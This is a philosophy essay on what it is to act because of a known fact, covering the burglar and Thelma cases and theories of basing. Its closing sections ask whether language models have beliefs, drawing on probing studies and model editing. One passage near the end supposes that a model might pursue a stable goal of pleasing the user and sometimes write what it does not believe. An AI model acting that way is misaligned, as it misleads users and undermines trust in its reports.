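Johannes Roessler argues that a person deciding what to do is trying to get the facts right and act accordingly, and so must regard the resulting action as partly explained by the facts. He thinks no common kind view can allow this, because in the bad case there is no such fact to explain the action. But the weak view does allow it, since Ann's being on Beech Street can be part of why Sam goes there even though explanations of that kind don't always need a fact.

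*Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation* (Magnus and Cohen 2003) also sets out a positive argument that knowledge moves people only through belief. Many philosophers think that causes work locally, so whatever starts Sam's legs moving must be inside Sam. But he can't know that Ann is on Beech Street unless she is there, so his knowledge depends on something outside him. Belief faces a similar difficulty, since what a belief is about may also depend on things outside the believer. The usual answer is that an inner representation causes the action. If so, any effects of knowledge come from that same representation, and knowledge adds no effects beyond those of belief.

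A disjunctivist might object that the weak view is incoherent, because Sam's knowledge can't help explain his walk if the appearance that Ann is there is all that produces it. Cunningham answers on behalf of the weak view with an idea from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. When hot water cracks a glass, the momentum of particular molecules causes the crack, but the water's temperature also explains it, because a high temperature guarantees that some molecules or other will hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, in which the temperature "programs for" a property that causes the crack. Sam's knowledge could explain his walk in the same way, by guaranteeing that it appears to him that Ann is there. Cunningham adds that even beliefs may explain actions only in this way, with brain states causing the actions.

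The comparison with hot water is not perfect. Citing the temperature is helpful because it leaves out unnecessary detail, since many other arrangements of molecules would have cracked the glass too. Citing knowledge adds detail, because Sam would have set out even if he had merely believed that Ann was there. But the added detail can be useful because, as Cunningham says, we learn from it that Sam's action fits the facts by more than luck. It also gives us some reason to think he was warranted. This seems enough to make the weak view coherent, even if "program explanation" is not quite the right name for it.

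### Thelma's dates

To refute the weak view, a disjunctivist needs an example of someone who meets all the view's conditions for the good case but is not in it. Cunningham's example is Thelma, a tennis fan who has read on the official website that Wimbledon runs from 2 to 15 July. Because of this, she intends to put off visiting her parents until after the 15th.

Thelma has brain surgery in her sleep, without her knowledge. From then on, if she consciously considers when to visit her parents, she will forget having read the website and will seem to remember a newsreader announcing the same dates. She would have this apparent memory whatever the real dates were, so it could not give her knowledge. But she has already decided when to visit and never considers the question again, so the surgery never has any effect.

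Cunningham argues that Thelma still knows the dates. Her belief still comes from the website, and a person can know something even if they could easily have come to believe it in a worse way. A skater who has just seen the ice crack under someone else knows it is thin, even if he could easily have relied on an untrustworthy friend instead. Thelma still intends to postpone her visit because she believes Wimbledon is on. But she can no longer reason from her knowledge of the dates to the conclusion that she should wait, because she would lose that knowledge if she started to reason.

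The argument's next premise is Cunningham's claim that doing something because p requires a general ability to reason consciously from the known fact that p to the conclusion to do it. Thelma lacks this ability, so although she still intends to wait, it is no longer *because Wimbledon is on those dates*. Yet her belief is true, she knows it to be true, and it motivates her intention in the ordinary way. Both common kind views define the good case using only these conditions, so they seem to imply, wrongly, that she is in it. A disjunctivist can say that she lacks the special relation, which requires the ability.

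Cunningham uses "general ability" to mean an ability that a temporary obstacle does not remove. A sprinter whose leg is numb because she slept on it still has the general ability to sprint, but she would lose it if a brain injury made the leg permanently numb. He thinks Thelma is like the sprinter with the brain injury. That seems fair, since a runner whose leg went numb at the start of every race couldn't sprint either. One might object that Thelma can still reason about the dates of tennis tournaments, and that this ability is what matters. Cunningham replies that she would also need to be able to use it in this particular case, and that she can't.

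A critic would do better to reject the premise that acting because p requires this ability. Cunningham supports the premise by arguing that people who act because p are responsible for what they do, so they must be able to control it, and that they exercise this control by reasoning consciously about what to do. Someone who acts because p will tend to reason from p when they deliberate, and given the reasons-knowledge thesis, it is plausible that they will reason from their knowledge that p.

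The last step is the weak one. Thelma can still deliberate about when to visit her parents, and if she did, she would reason from the belief that Wimbledon runs until the 15th and decide to wait. So she has as much control over her plans as responsibility seems to require. She can no longer keep her *knowledge* of the dates while she deliberates, but the reasons-knowledge thesis requires only that she know the dates if she intends to wait because of them, and she does know them.

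The surgery also seems unlikely to change why Thelma intends to wait. Before it, she intended to wait because of dates she had read on the website. Afterwards, the same memory supports the same intention, and the surgery changes only what would happen if she did something she never does. Similarly, a driver who brakes because a child has run into the road could usually have reasoned their way to braking, but that ability needn't play any part in the braking.

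If acting because p requires an ability to reason *consciously* from p, a system without consciousness could never act because of a fact, no matter how good its information was or how closely its behaviour followed the facts. A premise that rules out so much needs more support than Cunningham's argument from responsibility provides.

A critic can accept the premise and still resist the conclusion by adding the ability to the list of parts. The good case would then consist of a motivating belief, its truth, the agent's knowledge of it, and the ability to reason from that knowledge. Cunningham calls this ad hoc because he thinks anyone who breaks acting because p into parts should break up the ability in the same way, into an ability to reason from a belief, plus the belief's being true and known. Thelma would then have the ability after all, and the common kind view could not explain what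 is wrong with her case.

But abilities often can't be broken up like this, for ordinary reasons. Suppose a man can carry a certain bucket across a yard, and the bucket is full of water. If it leaks whenever someone lifts it, he can't carry it across full. We don't need a special kind of carrying to explain this. Similarly, Thelma can reason from her belief, and her belief is knowledge, but it stops being knowledge when she starts to reason from it. A defender of the weak view can say this without being ad hoc, and then Thelma's case doesn't support the disjunctive view.

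### The burglar

Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that knowledge sometimes explains an action better than true belief does. His example is a burglar who ransacks a house all night, at growing risk of discovery. A reasonable explanation is that he went in knowing there was a diamond in the house. Suppose instead that his belief was true but rested on a mistaken tip that the diamond was under the bed, when it was really in a drawer. He would probably have looked under the bed, decided that the tip was worthless, and gone home.

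Williamson argues that, given suitable background conditions, a burglar is more likely to search a house all night if he knows there is a diamond in it than if he believes this truly without knowing it. He thinks that replacing "knew" with "believed truly" therefore makes the explanation worse, because the search is less likely given true belief than given knowledge.

One could try to replace knowledge with a condition more demanding than true belief, such as true belief that doesn't depend on any false assumption. Williamson's answer, as McGlynn (2008) describes it, is to change the story so that the burglar's belief depends on nothing false but still isn't knowledge, because misleading evidence that he could easily come across would make him give it up. Williamson admits that he can't rule out every possible substitute in advance. Instead, for any condition that differs from knowledge,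 he suggests looking for a case in which the difference affects how long the burglar stays.

In *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, Logins defends Williamson against several replies. Magnus and Cohen suggest that the burglar persists because he has a belief that will survive scrutiny. Logins objects that this means either a stubborn belief, which many burglars who know about a diamond don't have, or a belief so secure that it is really knowledge. But these don't seem to be the only options. A belief might survive everything the burglar finds that night without being either stubborn or knowledge, perhaps because his false tip was about the attic and he never gets that far. A better objection to Magnus and Cohen is that saying the burglar "had a belief that would last the night" comes close to restating the persistence we wanted to explain.

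Bernard Molyneux imagines an exact physical duplicate of the burglar, who replaces him just before he reaches the house. The duplicate would also search all night, though he has never learned anything about the house and doesn't know about the diamond. Logins replies that knowledge can explain some searches without explaining every similar one. This is true, but it does not explain why the duplicate and the burglar behave so much alike.

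Jens Kipper gives the best reply. If the burglar keeps believing that there is a diamond in the house, he will probably keep searching, whether or not he knows there is one. Kipper shows that this continuing belief is more strongly correlated with the search than knowledge is. Logins answers that something can accompany an action without causing it, as digestion accompanies an afternoon walk around the office. But everyone in this debate agrees that the burglar searches because of what he believes, whereas nobody thinks that digestion guides a walk. Logins also objects that Kipper's argument would make every earlier state dispensable, including the burglar's initial beliefs and desires, which is a fair point against anyone who wants to remove knowledge from explanations altogether.

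Knowledge can help explain what the burglar does, though, without motivating him in any special way. Logins explains the advantage of knowledge by its resilience. A burglar who knows that there is a diamond in the house will usually go on believing it after finding the safe empty, while a burglar who merely has a true belief may well give it up. So knowing at midnight helps to explain why he still believes at three in the morning. But a burglar who merely believes may also still be searching at three, and nothing in Williamson's example suggests that the two burglars' beliefs motivate them in different ways. A defender of the weak common kind view can accept that knowledge explains the all-night search better than true belief does. A disjunctivist would have to say what the special relation adds for the burglar who knows, when the ordinary relation between belief and action is enough to keep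 the other one searching.

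## What separates using a reason from merely having it?

A burglar's knowledge that there is a diamond in a house explains why he ransacks the house only if he is acting on that knowledge. He might know about the diamond but be looking for a letter that would ruin him. In that case the diamond gives him a reason to search, but he is not searching for that reason.

*Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?* (Moore 2023) gives a more ordinary example. Smith, a coach, sends his daughter onto the field near the end of a match. It is her turn to play, which is a good reason to send her on, and he would also love her to score the winning goal. But Smith never shows favouritism, so he sends her on only because it is her turn. We can add a second coach, Jones, whose daughter is also next on the rota. Jones knows that it is her turn and agrees that players should take turns, but he sends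 her on because he wants her to score. Both coaches could truthfully tell a complaining parent that it was the girl's turn. But if it had been another child's turn, Smith would have sent on that child, and Jones would still have sent on his daughter. Jones's decision was fair, but he deserves no credit for fairness because he didn't send her on because it was her turn.

Jones and Smith have the same ground for acting, but only Smith bases what he does on it. Philosophers developed most theories of basing for beliefs, where the same contrast arises. In Moore's example, the evidence convinces one juror that a defendant is innocent. Another juror hears the same evidence, stays undecided, and then makes up his mind by reading his horoscope.

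### Causes that take the wrong route

The obvious difference between the coaches is that the rota led to Smith's decision but not to Jones's. According to the causal theory, as Blake-Turner formulates it in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, someone does something on the basis of a consideration if the consideration causes them to do it in the right way. A cause may start something or sustain it, the way a rope holds up a hanging plant.

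The words "in the right way" are there because of a problem Davidson himself raised. In his example, which *On deviant causal chains* (2009) quotes, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief favours letting go and causes him to let go, but he doesn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Hornsby's blushing man was an easier case because his belief did not favour blushing. In the climber's case, the problem is the route from the belief to the movement, which philosophers call a deviant causal chain.

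Kevin McCain's solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, is to count only direct causes. A cause is direct if changing it would change the effect even while everything else relevant stayed fixed. On McCain's theory, a belief is based on a set of reasons if each of them directly causes it and together they would be enough to cause it without any other direct causes. If we apply this to action, the climber's thought fails the test, because it opens his hand only by unnerving him, and he would have kept his grip if his nerves had stayed steady despite the thought.

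But this rules out too much. Suppose someone infers from tracks in the snow that a fox has been in the garden, and infers from this that the hens are in danger. On McCain's theory, the belief about the hens is not based on the tracks. McCain can reply that the belief still *depends* on the tracks. This reply seems less satisfactory for actions, because people often form a plan for a reason and carry it out hours later. The reason then affects the action only through the plan, but it would be odd to deny that they acted for that reason.

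Another approach is to ask why the reason had its effect. Ru Ye proposes that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. In *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), Errol Lord similarly proposes that someone acts for a motivating reason if they act in virtue of conceiving of it as favouring the action. Davidson's climber doesn't meet this condition if the thought of letting go would have unnerved him whether or not he saw anything in favour of doing so.

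Núñez (2020), reviewing *The Importance of Being Rational*, changes the story so that the climber does meet the condition. The climber is holding a friend by the hand and realises that he will survive only if he lets go. He sees this as a reason to let go, and seeing it as a reason horrifies him so much that his hand opens. He still isn't acting for that reason. This case seems to defeat Lord's proposal as it stands, and I can't see how Ye's would avoid the same problem.

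Several philosophers now appeal to dispositions instead. Ernest Sosa imagines a fragile vase that falls to the floor. As it lands, a demon shatters it with a ray powerful enough to break anything. The vase was fragile and it broke when it fell, but its breaking did not manifest its fragility. Similarly, the climber may be disposed to do what his survival requires, but when his hand opens, as his survival requires, its opening does not manifest that disposition. Blake-Turner raises the worry that the difference between manifesting a disposition and merely matching it may be the original problem again. He replies that manifestation is at least a general phenomenon, found in vases as well as people. This is some progress, though it doesn't tell us how to recognise a manifestation.

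None of this shows that a reason can do without causing anything, and Jones is a good example of why it can't.

### Reasons on standby

A natural way to test whether a reason made a difference is to ask what would have happened without it. This works for Smith and Jones, but it fails when someone has more reasons than they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, where the corner legs could hold it up without the middle one, and the middle one without them. Suppose a third coach would have sent his daughter on for the rota alone, or for the goal alone, and in fact both move him. He would still send her on if we took away either reason, so removing one at a time would lead us to conclude, wrongly, that neither influenced him.

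Philosophers call this overdetermination. It shows that an agent can use a reason even when the action would have happened without it. In 1971, Keith Lehrer described a case that he took to show that a belief can even rest on a reason that doesn't cause it at all.

A lawyer is defending a man suspected of eight murders. All the evidence indicates that he committed the first seven, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth too. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, which indicate that his client is innocent of the eighth, so he believes it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows this, and he recognises that it does. But like everyone else, he badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and the reasoning alone could not overcome that wish. Only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer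 thought that the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent. If he is right, and knowledge requires believing for a good reason, then the lawyer's belief must be based on the reasoning, although the reasoning doesn't produce or sustain it.

Alvin Goldman disagreed, arguing that if the cards alone fix what the lawyer believes, he doesn't know that his client is innocent. This seems right, because without the cards the lawyer would have gone on believing that his client was guilty, even with the proof of his innocence in front of him. The lawyer has an excellent reason to believe his client is innocent, but he doesn't use it to settle his own opinion. Lehrer's verdict may be tempting because the lawyer can explain the proof to a jury, and the jurors could then come to know from it that the man is innocent.

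Marshall Swain tried to keep Lehrer's verdict without giving up the link between basing and causing. On his theory, a belief can be based on a reason that did not cause it, provided the reason would have caused it if the belief's actual causes had been absent and the person had still held both the reason and the belief. In the lawyer's case, we imagine that the cards are absent but he still believes his client is innocent. His wish to see one killer blamed for everything must then be absent too, since it would have prevented the belief. Without that wish, nothing stops the reasoning from convincing him, so on Swain's theory his belief is based on it.

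Joseph Tolliver objects to Swain's theory with the example of a physics student who measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She knows that either can be calculated from the other. Her belief about the period is clearly based on her belief about the length, and not the other way round. But if she had held both beliefs without measuring the length, her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period. One might reply that she would need a new inference to get from the period back to the length, and that Swain could exclude cases that require one.

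That reply wouldn't help with Jones. Perhaps he would have followed the rota if he hadn't cared who scored. Swain's theory, applied to action, would then count the rota among his reasons this afternoon, even though he ignored it. But a reason that would have moved him in other circumstances isn't necessarily one he acted on, just as a backup generator that would have lit the house in a power cut isn't lighting it now.

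### Believing that it is a reason

The lawyer does believe that the complicated reasoning is a good reason to think his client innocent. On a doxastic (belief-based) theory of basing, an appropriate belief of this sort is enough. Tolliver held a theory of this kind, and added a condition so that the student's belief about the pendulum's period counts as based on her belief about its length, and not the reverse. Learning the length would make her more confident about the period, but learning the period would not make her more confident about the length, because she needed the length to calculate the period.

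The usual objection is that many agents have no beliefs about their reasons. A young child can believe that it is raining because she hears it on the roof, without having any idea of evidence. People may also have reasons they are unaware of and so cannot judge to be good. One reply is to require less than a belief. Paul Moser describes a direct awareness that one thing supports another, like being aware of thirst before thinking "I'm thirsty". This allows the child to count as using a reason, but it leaves much unexplained about what she is aware of.

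Using a reason also takes more than believing that it is a good one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ezekiel accepts whatever his cult leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be very strange if Ezekiel's belief that he had eggs for breakfast now rested on his belief in God.

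Blake-Turner gives a less exotic example. Chun remembers driving a long way yesterday after filling up the car. Today Chun sees that the fuel gauge reads half full and recognises that this is evidence of a long drive. Chun might now base the belief partly on the gauge, but might also go on believing it purely from memory. If that is possible, judging that something is a reason for a belief isn't the same as believing on the basis of it. Kieran Setiya has argued that basing requires a causal connection only for action, and that basing a belief on evidence is just having the belief and regarding the evidence as evidence. Chun's case suggests that basing a belief on evidence requires a causal connection too.

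Keith Allen Korcz combines the two approaches. On his theory, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it in an appropriate way, or if the person judges the reason to be a good one and this judgement comes from the reason and the belief. Ezekiel fails because his judgement comes from Exidor. Critics call the combination ad hoc. Korcz can reply that people take account of evidence both by being influenced by it and by reflecting on it. That is true, but someone can reflect on a reason and approve of it, yet act on something else, as people do when they agree that they ought to give to charity but keep their money.

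### Facts that an agent knows but can't use

Jones could have acted on the rota, but in a case from Lord's work, Lois has a ground that she isn't able to act on. She finds out that the fish she ordered contains salmonella, which ought to stop her from eating it. But she reasonably believes that salmonella is one of the many harmless bacteria in food, so she still intends to eat the fish.

Lord thinks that rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one *possesses*, and that knowing a fact isn't enough to possess it as a reason. As Núñez summarises the account, a person possesses a fact as a reason for doing something if and only if they are in a position both to know the fact and to manifest knowledge of how to use it as a reason for doing that thing.

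Being in a position to know something requires less than knowing it. In the thesis that preceded the book, Lord (2013) describes reading a magazine at breakfast while his wife tells him, clearly and from ten feet away, that he must collect their son from school. He doesn't take it in, but he is in a position to know it because he only needs to pay attention. He is not in a position to know what is written on a slip of paper hidden in a book on his shelf. Lord accepts that the line between these cases is vague, since he thinks "rational" is vague too.

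Lois easily meets this first condition but fails the second, because she doesn't know how to use the salmonella as a reason not to eat the fish. Lord concludes that she doesn't have this reason, because the reasons someone has are supposed to bear on what it is rational for them to do. If Lois eats the fish, she makes a terrible mistake, but she isn't being irrational given what she reasonably believes about salmonella. The salmonella is still a normative reason not to eat the fish, and Lois still has the information, but it isn't one of the reasons she has because she can't use it in deciding whether to eat.

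She can't use the fact for some purposes, but she can use it for others. If a waiter asked which bacteria were in the fish, she could answer "salmonella", and do so because it contains salmonella. So she isn't a counterexample to Hyman's view that knowing a fact is being able to act because of it, since that view doesn't require being able to act on the fact in every way. Whether an agent has a usable reason therefore depends on what the reason is for.

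A person can also be moved by a fact without knowing how to use it. In Blake-Turner's example, Geri defuses a bomb by cutting the blue wire, and on this type of bomb the wire's being blue is an excellent reason to cut it. But Geri believes that cutting any blue wire defuses any bomb, and would have cut this one even if doing so would have set off the bomb. The wire's colour is Geri's motivating reason and happens to be a good one, but the fact that it is good plays no part in why Geri cuts the wire. Lord and Sylvan make the same point about belief in *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)*. A man sees Terry's car in the driveway and concludes, by fallacious reasoning, that Terry took the bus to work. He would conclude the same on a Wednesday, when Terry carpools and the car in the driveway is no evidence that Terry took the bus.

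It is harder to say what knowing how to use a reason consists in. In *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?*, Way imagines a better-informed Lois, who knows that salmonella is dangerous and that the fish will be tasty. The taste is a reason to eat it, but an outweighed one, and it isn't clear that there is any right way for her to use it. Lord explains the know-how partly by dispositions, roughly to do the thing whenever the fact is a reason to do it. But a disposition to eat the fish whenever its taste is a reason to eat it could make Lois seriously ill. The definition could instead require a disposition to eat it when the taste is a *sufficient* reason, but whether a reason is sufficient depends on what other reasons there are. Way argues that these would have to be the other reasons she possesses, which makes the definition of possession circular. We can still detect possession without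 the definition, because we can test whether Lois can use the taste as a reason by offering her a fish that is safe.

In the thesis, Lord discusses a worse consequence, involving a sociopath called Bob. Bob knows that stabbing his victim will cause her great pain, but he isn't disposed to treat this as a reason not to do it. On Lord's account, he doesn't possess the reason, so he may not be irrational in ignoring it. Lord replies that Bob has other, decisive reasons to start treating her pain as a reason, but it is doubtful that Bob could use those reasons either. The objection is serious for Lord because he thinks that what people ought to do depends only on the reasons they possess. It is a weaker objection to the claim that Bob can't use her pain as a reason, which seems to be true.

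Schroeder (2019), in *The Importance of Being in a Position to Know*, thinks that Lord is right to add a practical condition and that nobody had argued for one so explicitly before. But he rejects Lord's requirement that a possessed reason be true. On Lord's account, Bernie, whose glass contains petrol, can't possess the reason that it contains gin and tonic. He has only the fact that it *looks* like gin and tonic, which Schroeder thinks is a much weaker reason to take a sip. Bernie then seems less rational than a friend with a real gin and tonic, although everything has looked the same to both of them. The practical condition doesn't depend on the truth requirement. Someone who wrongly believed that their fish contained salmonella, and knew what salmonella does, could use that belief in just the way that Lois can't use her knowledge.

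### How much reflection does it take?

Most people who act for a reason don't stop to think that it is a reason. Smith, for example, looks at the rota and sends his daughter on. In the thesis, Lord sets four conditions for *treating* a fact as a reason. The first is that the agent believes the fact. The second is that this belief disposes them to act. The third is that they are disposed, when deliberating, to think that the fact counts in favour of the action. The fourth is that this third condition explains why the belief disposes them to act.

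The last two conditions are meant to exclude cases like the following. A neuroscientist implants a chip in a man's brain that inclines him to turn on the air conditioner whenever he believes that it's hot. He loves the heat and wants to save on his electricity bill, so he sees nothing in favour of turning it on. His belief that it's hot leads him to turn it on, but he doesn't treat the heat as a reason to do so.

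Lord thinks that his dog can treat being called as a reason to come, and that his toddler can treat the taste of her cereal as a reason to eat breakfast, though neither grasps the concept of a reason well enough to have beliefs about reasons. This is plausible for the toddler. It is less clear what it would be for a dog to deliberate about whether to come, and Lord says he isn't strongly committed to the example.

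Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, distinguishes things agents do because doing them is in fact reasonable from things they do partly because they are aware of their reasons *as* reasons. Only the second kind counts, for him, as acting for reasons. Infants, dogs and rats act intelligently and respond to reasons, but never knowingly, and adults often do the same. Someone who sprints after the last bus may have no idea whether they are running to reach it before it leaves or to make the driver notice them and wait. Butterfill's distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that the runner has no reason. It might only show that people can act for reasons they couldn't state.

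Hans-Johann Glock has suggested that animals can act for reasons, and Alvarez has replied that this requires thoughts too complex for them. The two usual requirements for acting for a reason are that a consideration appear to the agent to favour the action and that the agent act in light of it. Alvarez argues that most animals can't meet the first, because what favours an action is a fact, and appreciating a fact requires grasping something with the structure of a statement.

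One reply starts from Dancy's view that reasons are states of affairs. An animal might be able to register one, such as food behind a door, without thinking anything like a sentence about it. Another reply is that there is some evidence that animals respond to evidential support as well as to stimuli. Melis and Monsó argued in 2023 that some animals respond to complex defeaters, which are information that undermines evidence the animal already had. An animal that stops looking in one place after finding that its clue was misleading seems to be keeping track of how reliable the clue was.

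Some philosophers take acting in light of a consideration to mean only that the consideration can explain the action as the agent's reason. Animals could then meet the second requirement whenever they meet the first, but the second would add nothing. So the dispute is about whether something can appear to an animal to favour an action. This doesn't require a *belief* about reasons, or the capacity for conscious reasoning that Cunningham demanded in Thelma's case. But it does require more than reacting to a cue, because Geri and the man with the chip also do that. They lack any tendency to respond differently when the same fact stops favouring the same action. An animal with that tendency would have much of what people have when they act for reasons, even if it could never say what its reasons were.

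### Tests for any system

These theories suggest four tests for whether a person, an animal or a computer program is using a particular ground, and researchers can run versions of some of them on language models. Lord and Sylvan think of sensitivity to reasons as a competence, and treat what someone would have done in other circumstances as evidence of that competence, not as the competence itself. It makes sense to treat the results of these tests as evidence too.

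1. Does the information contribute to the action? Take it away from the agent, or block its effects, and see whether the action changes. If nothing changes, remove the agent's other reasons too, since either of two reasons may have been enough.

2. Does the action follow the fact? Change the fact itself and see whether the agent's information and behaviour change with it. Edmund, the skater whose careless friend told him that the ice was thin, passes the first test but fails this one.

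3. Can the agent use the fact in different tasks, and by different means? Lois can use the salmonella to answer a question but not to choose a meal. This test also helps with Núñez's climber. If opening his hand were not enough to release his friend, because a strap joined their wrists, someone letting go in order to survive would undo the strap. Horror would only open his fingers.

4. Does the agent treat the fact as favouring the action? Keep the fact the same and change what it supports. If Geri learns that cutting the blue wire would set off this particular bomb, and cuts it anyway because it is blue, then Geri is responding to the colour and not to what the colour is a reason for.

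## Can a language model know a fact and act because of it?

A chatbot that answers "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France seems to know the answer. Nearly all philosophers agree that anyone who knows something also believes it, which suggests that language models have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) reject this argument. People learn what words mean from dictionaries and which animals have passed from tracks in the snow, but dictionaries and snow only carry information and don't know anything. If a language model is like them, a user can learn the capital of France from it even though the model doesn't know it.

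If the reasons-knowledge thesis is true, a system that knows nothing can't act because of any fact, even if its behaviour follows the facts closely. To act because of a fact, a model would need something that counts as a belief, and that belief would have to count as knowledge.

Hofweber and colleagues think the less familiar obstacle to a model having beliefs is that a belief is correct only if it is true. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that they are, but does make one by believing it. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text seem to have a different standard, which is whether they help to predict the next token. A false representation of the world would meet that standard if it made prediction easier. So such a model might represent the world and still have no beliefs. But developers usually then fine-tune the model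 with human ratings, and the raters can reward truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this can make truth the standard for some of the model's states, and so turn them into beliefs.

Raters can reward only what looks true to them, which may be a problem. But the argument about prediction may also have an implausible consequence for human beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and that we track the truth, at least some of the time, as a by-product. If the process that shaped a state determined its standard of correctness, a human belief would be correct whenever it helped someone have children.

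### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state to play the role of a belief, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Such a state would be a pattern of activity with which a model marks a sentence as true or false, and which it then uses in working out what to write. Researchers look for these patterns with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity.

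The first is *accuracy*. The probe's readings should be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to be right, since we credit a model with beliefs partly to explain why it does so well. But a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Researchers have to test it on settled facts, which tend to share other properties, such as being easy to check online, and the probe may be detecting one of those instead. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve.

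*Coherence* requires that the beliefs fit together. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its denial as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change how the model marks it. The method should also work on combinations of sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't treat "even" and "odd" as both very likely. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be fairly coherent.

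*Uniformity* requires that the same way of reading the model's beliefs work for cities, numbers and job applicants alike. There is some evidence that models don't meet this condition. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly for our benefit, because without it we wouldn't know where to look for a model's beliefs. Uniformity is probably the least important condition for acting on a reason. An agent can book a room because the room is free without storing that belief in the same way as its beliefs about arithmetic.

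The last condition, *use*, requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers could push the model's internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards representing it as false and see whether the model now recommends the newspaper. In general, use is hard to test because a belief's effects depend on other factors. For example, a truthful model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would write different things.

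A belief must also be able to be wrong. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a grammatical test for this. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. If a probe shows that the model has marked the subject as plural, and switching the mark to singular corrects the verb, this is evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. They add that the test needs a theory of what the state is *supposed* to represent, since without one the state might just help cause the verb without representing anything. Researchers could look for false beliefs about the world in the same way, and a model would need such beliefs to act on one, as Othello did.

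### From representing to acting

Herrmann and Levinstein leave it open whether any model meets their four conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the case for internal representation, at least, is strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers used probes to determine from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. They then altered the activity that represented a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. So the model contained the information and used it. It also did equally well on games with an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training.

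Millière and Buckner report that later work found many local and sometimes conflicting rules inside Othello-GPT rather than a single consistent model of the board. This counts against a tidy representation of the board but not against representation itself, since people also find their way around a city with a jumble of landmarks and habits.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about belief, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Coding agents look promising on this view. They divide a task into parts, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. This behaviour is easy to describe in terms of what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve.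 But users set the goals, and an agent may begin each session with no memory of the last. Its training may also produce a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. Representationalism, which says a belief is an internal state with the right role, is more promising because researchers can inspect a model's internal states. But it also requires those states to guide behaviour fairly steadily.

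Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat. If a small change of wording produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal based on one set of beliefs. They suggest two replies. Each session might involve a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. Or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes write what it doesn't believe. The second reply makes the model's beliefs harder to discover. The first is less strange than it sounds, and an agent that lasts for one session may be enough for acting for a reason. For example, an agent that reads a calendar and books a room only has to keep its belief about the room until it makes the booking.

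### Tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge*, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, requires less than belief does. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it has an internal structure that causes its outputs to follow the rule, but no sentence stating the rule that an engineer could look up. This lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A database that contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has that fact explicitly. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs happen to fit it. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs may conform to a rule about pointed and floppy ears, and equally to one about the shape of their pupils.

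In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that some language models have tacit knowledge in this sense. Davies set three constraints. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, as a language model's text plainly does. The system must also be *causally systematic*, meaning that a single internal mechanism produces all the answers that depend on the same fact. For example, the same mechanism should produce "Paris" whether the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is located in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". A system that had memorised each prompt separately would give the same answers but use a different mechanism for each.

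The third constraint is that inputs with the same meaning must share some physical property that sends them to the same mechanism. Davies thought neural networks don't meet this constraint, because they represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations don't have to be identical. Inside a language model, words with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers, which may be enough to send them to the same mechanism.

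Budding's evidence comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They changed a small part of the network so that, for example, it would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated answers unchanged. One would expect this if the researchers had altered a mechanism that the paraphrases share. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, they would have changed only one answer. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of the network could work about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the fact.

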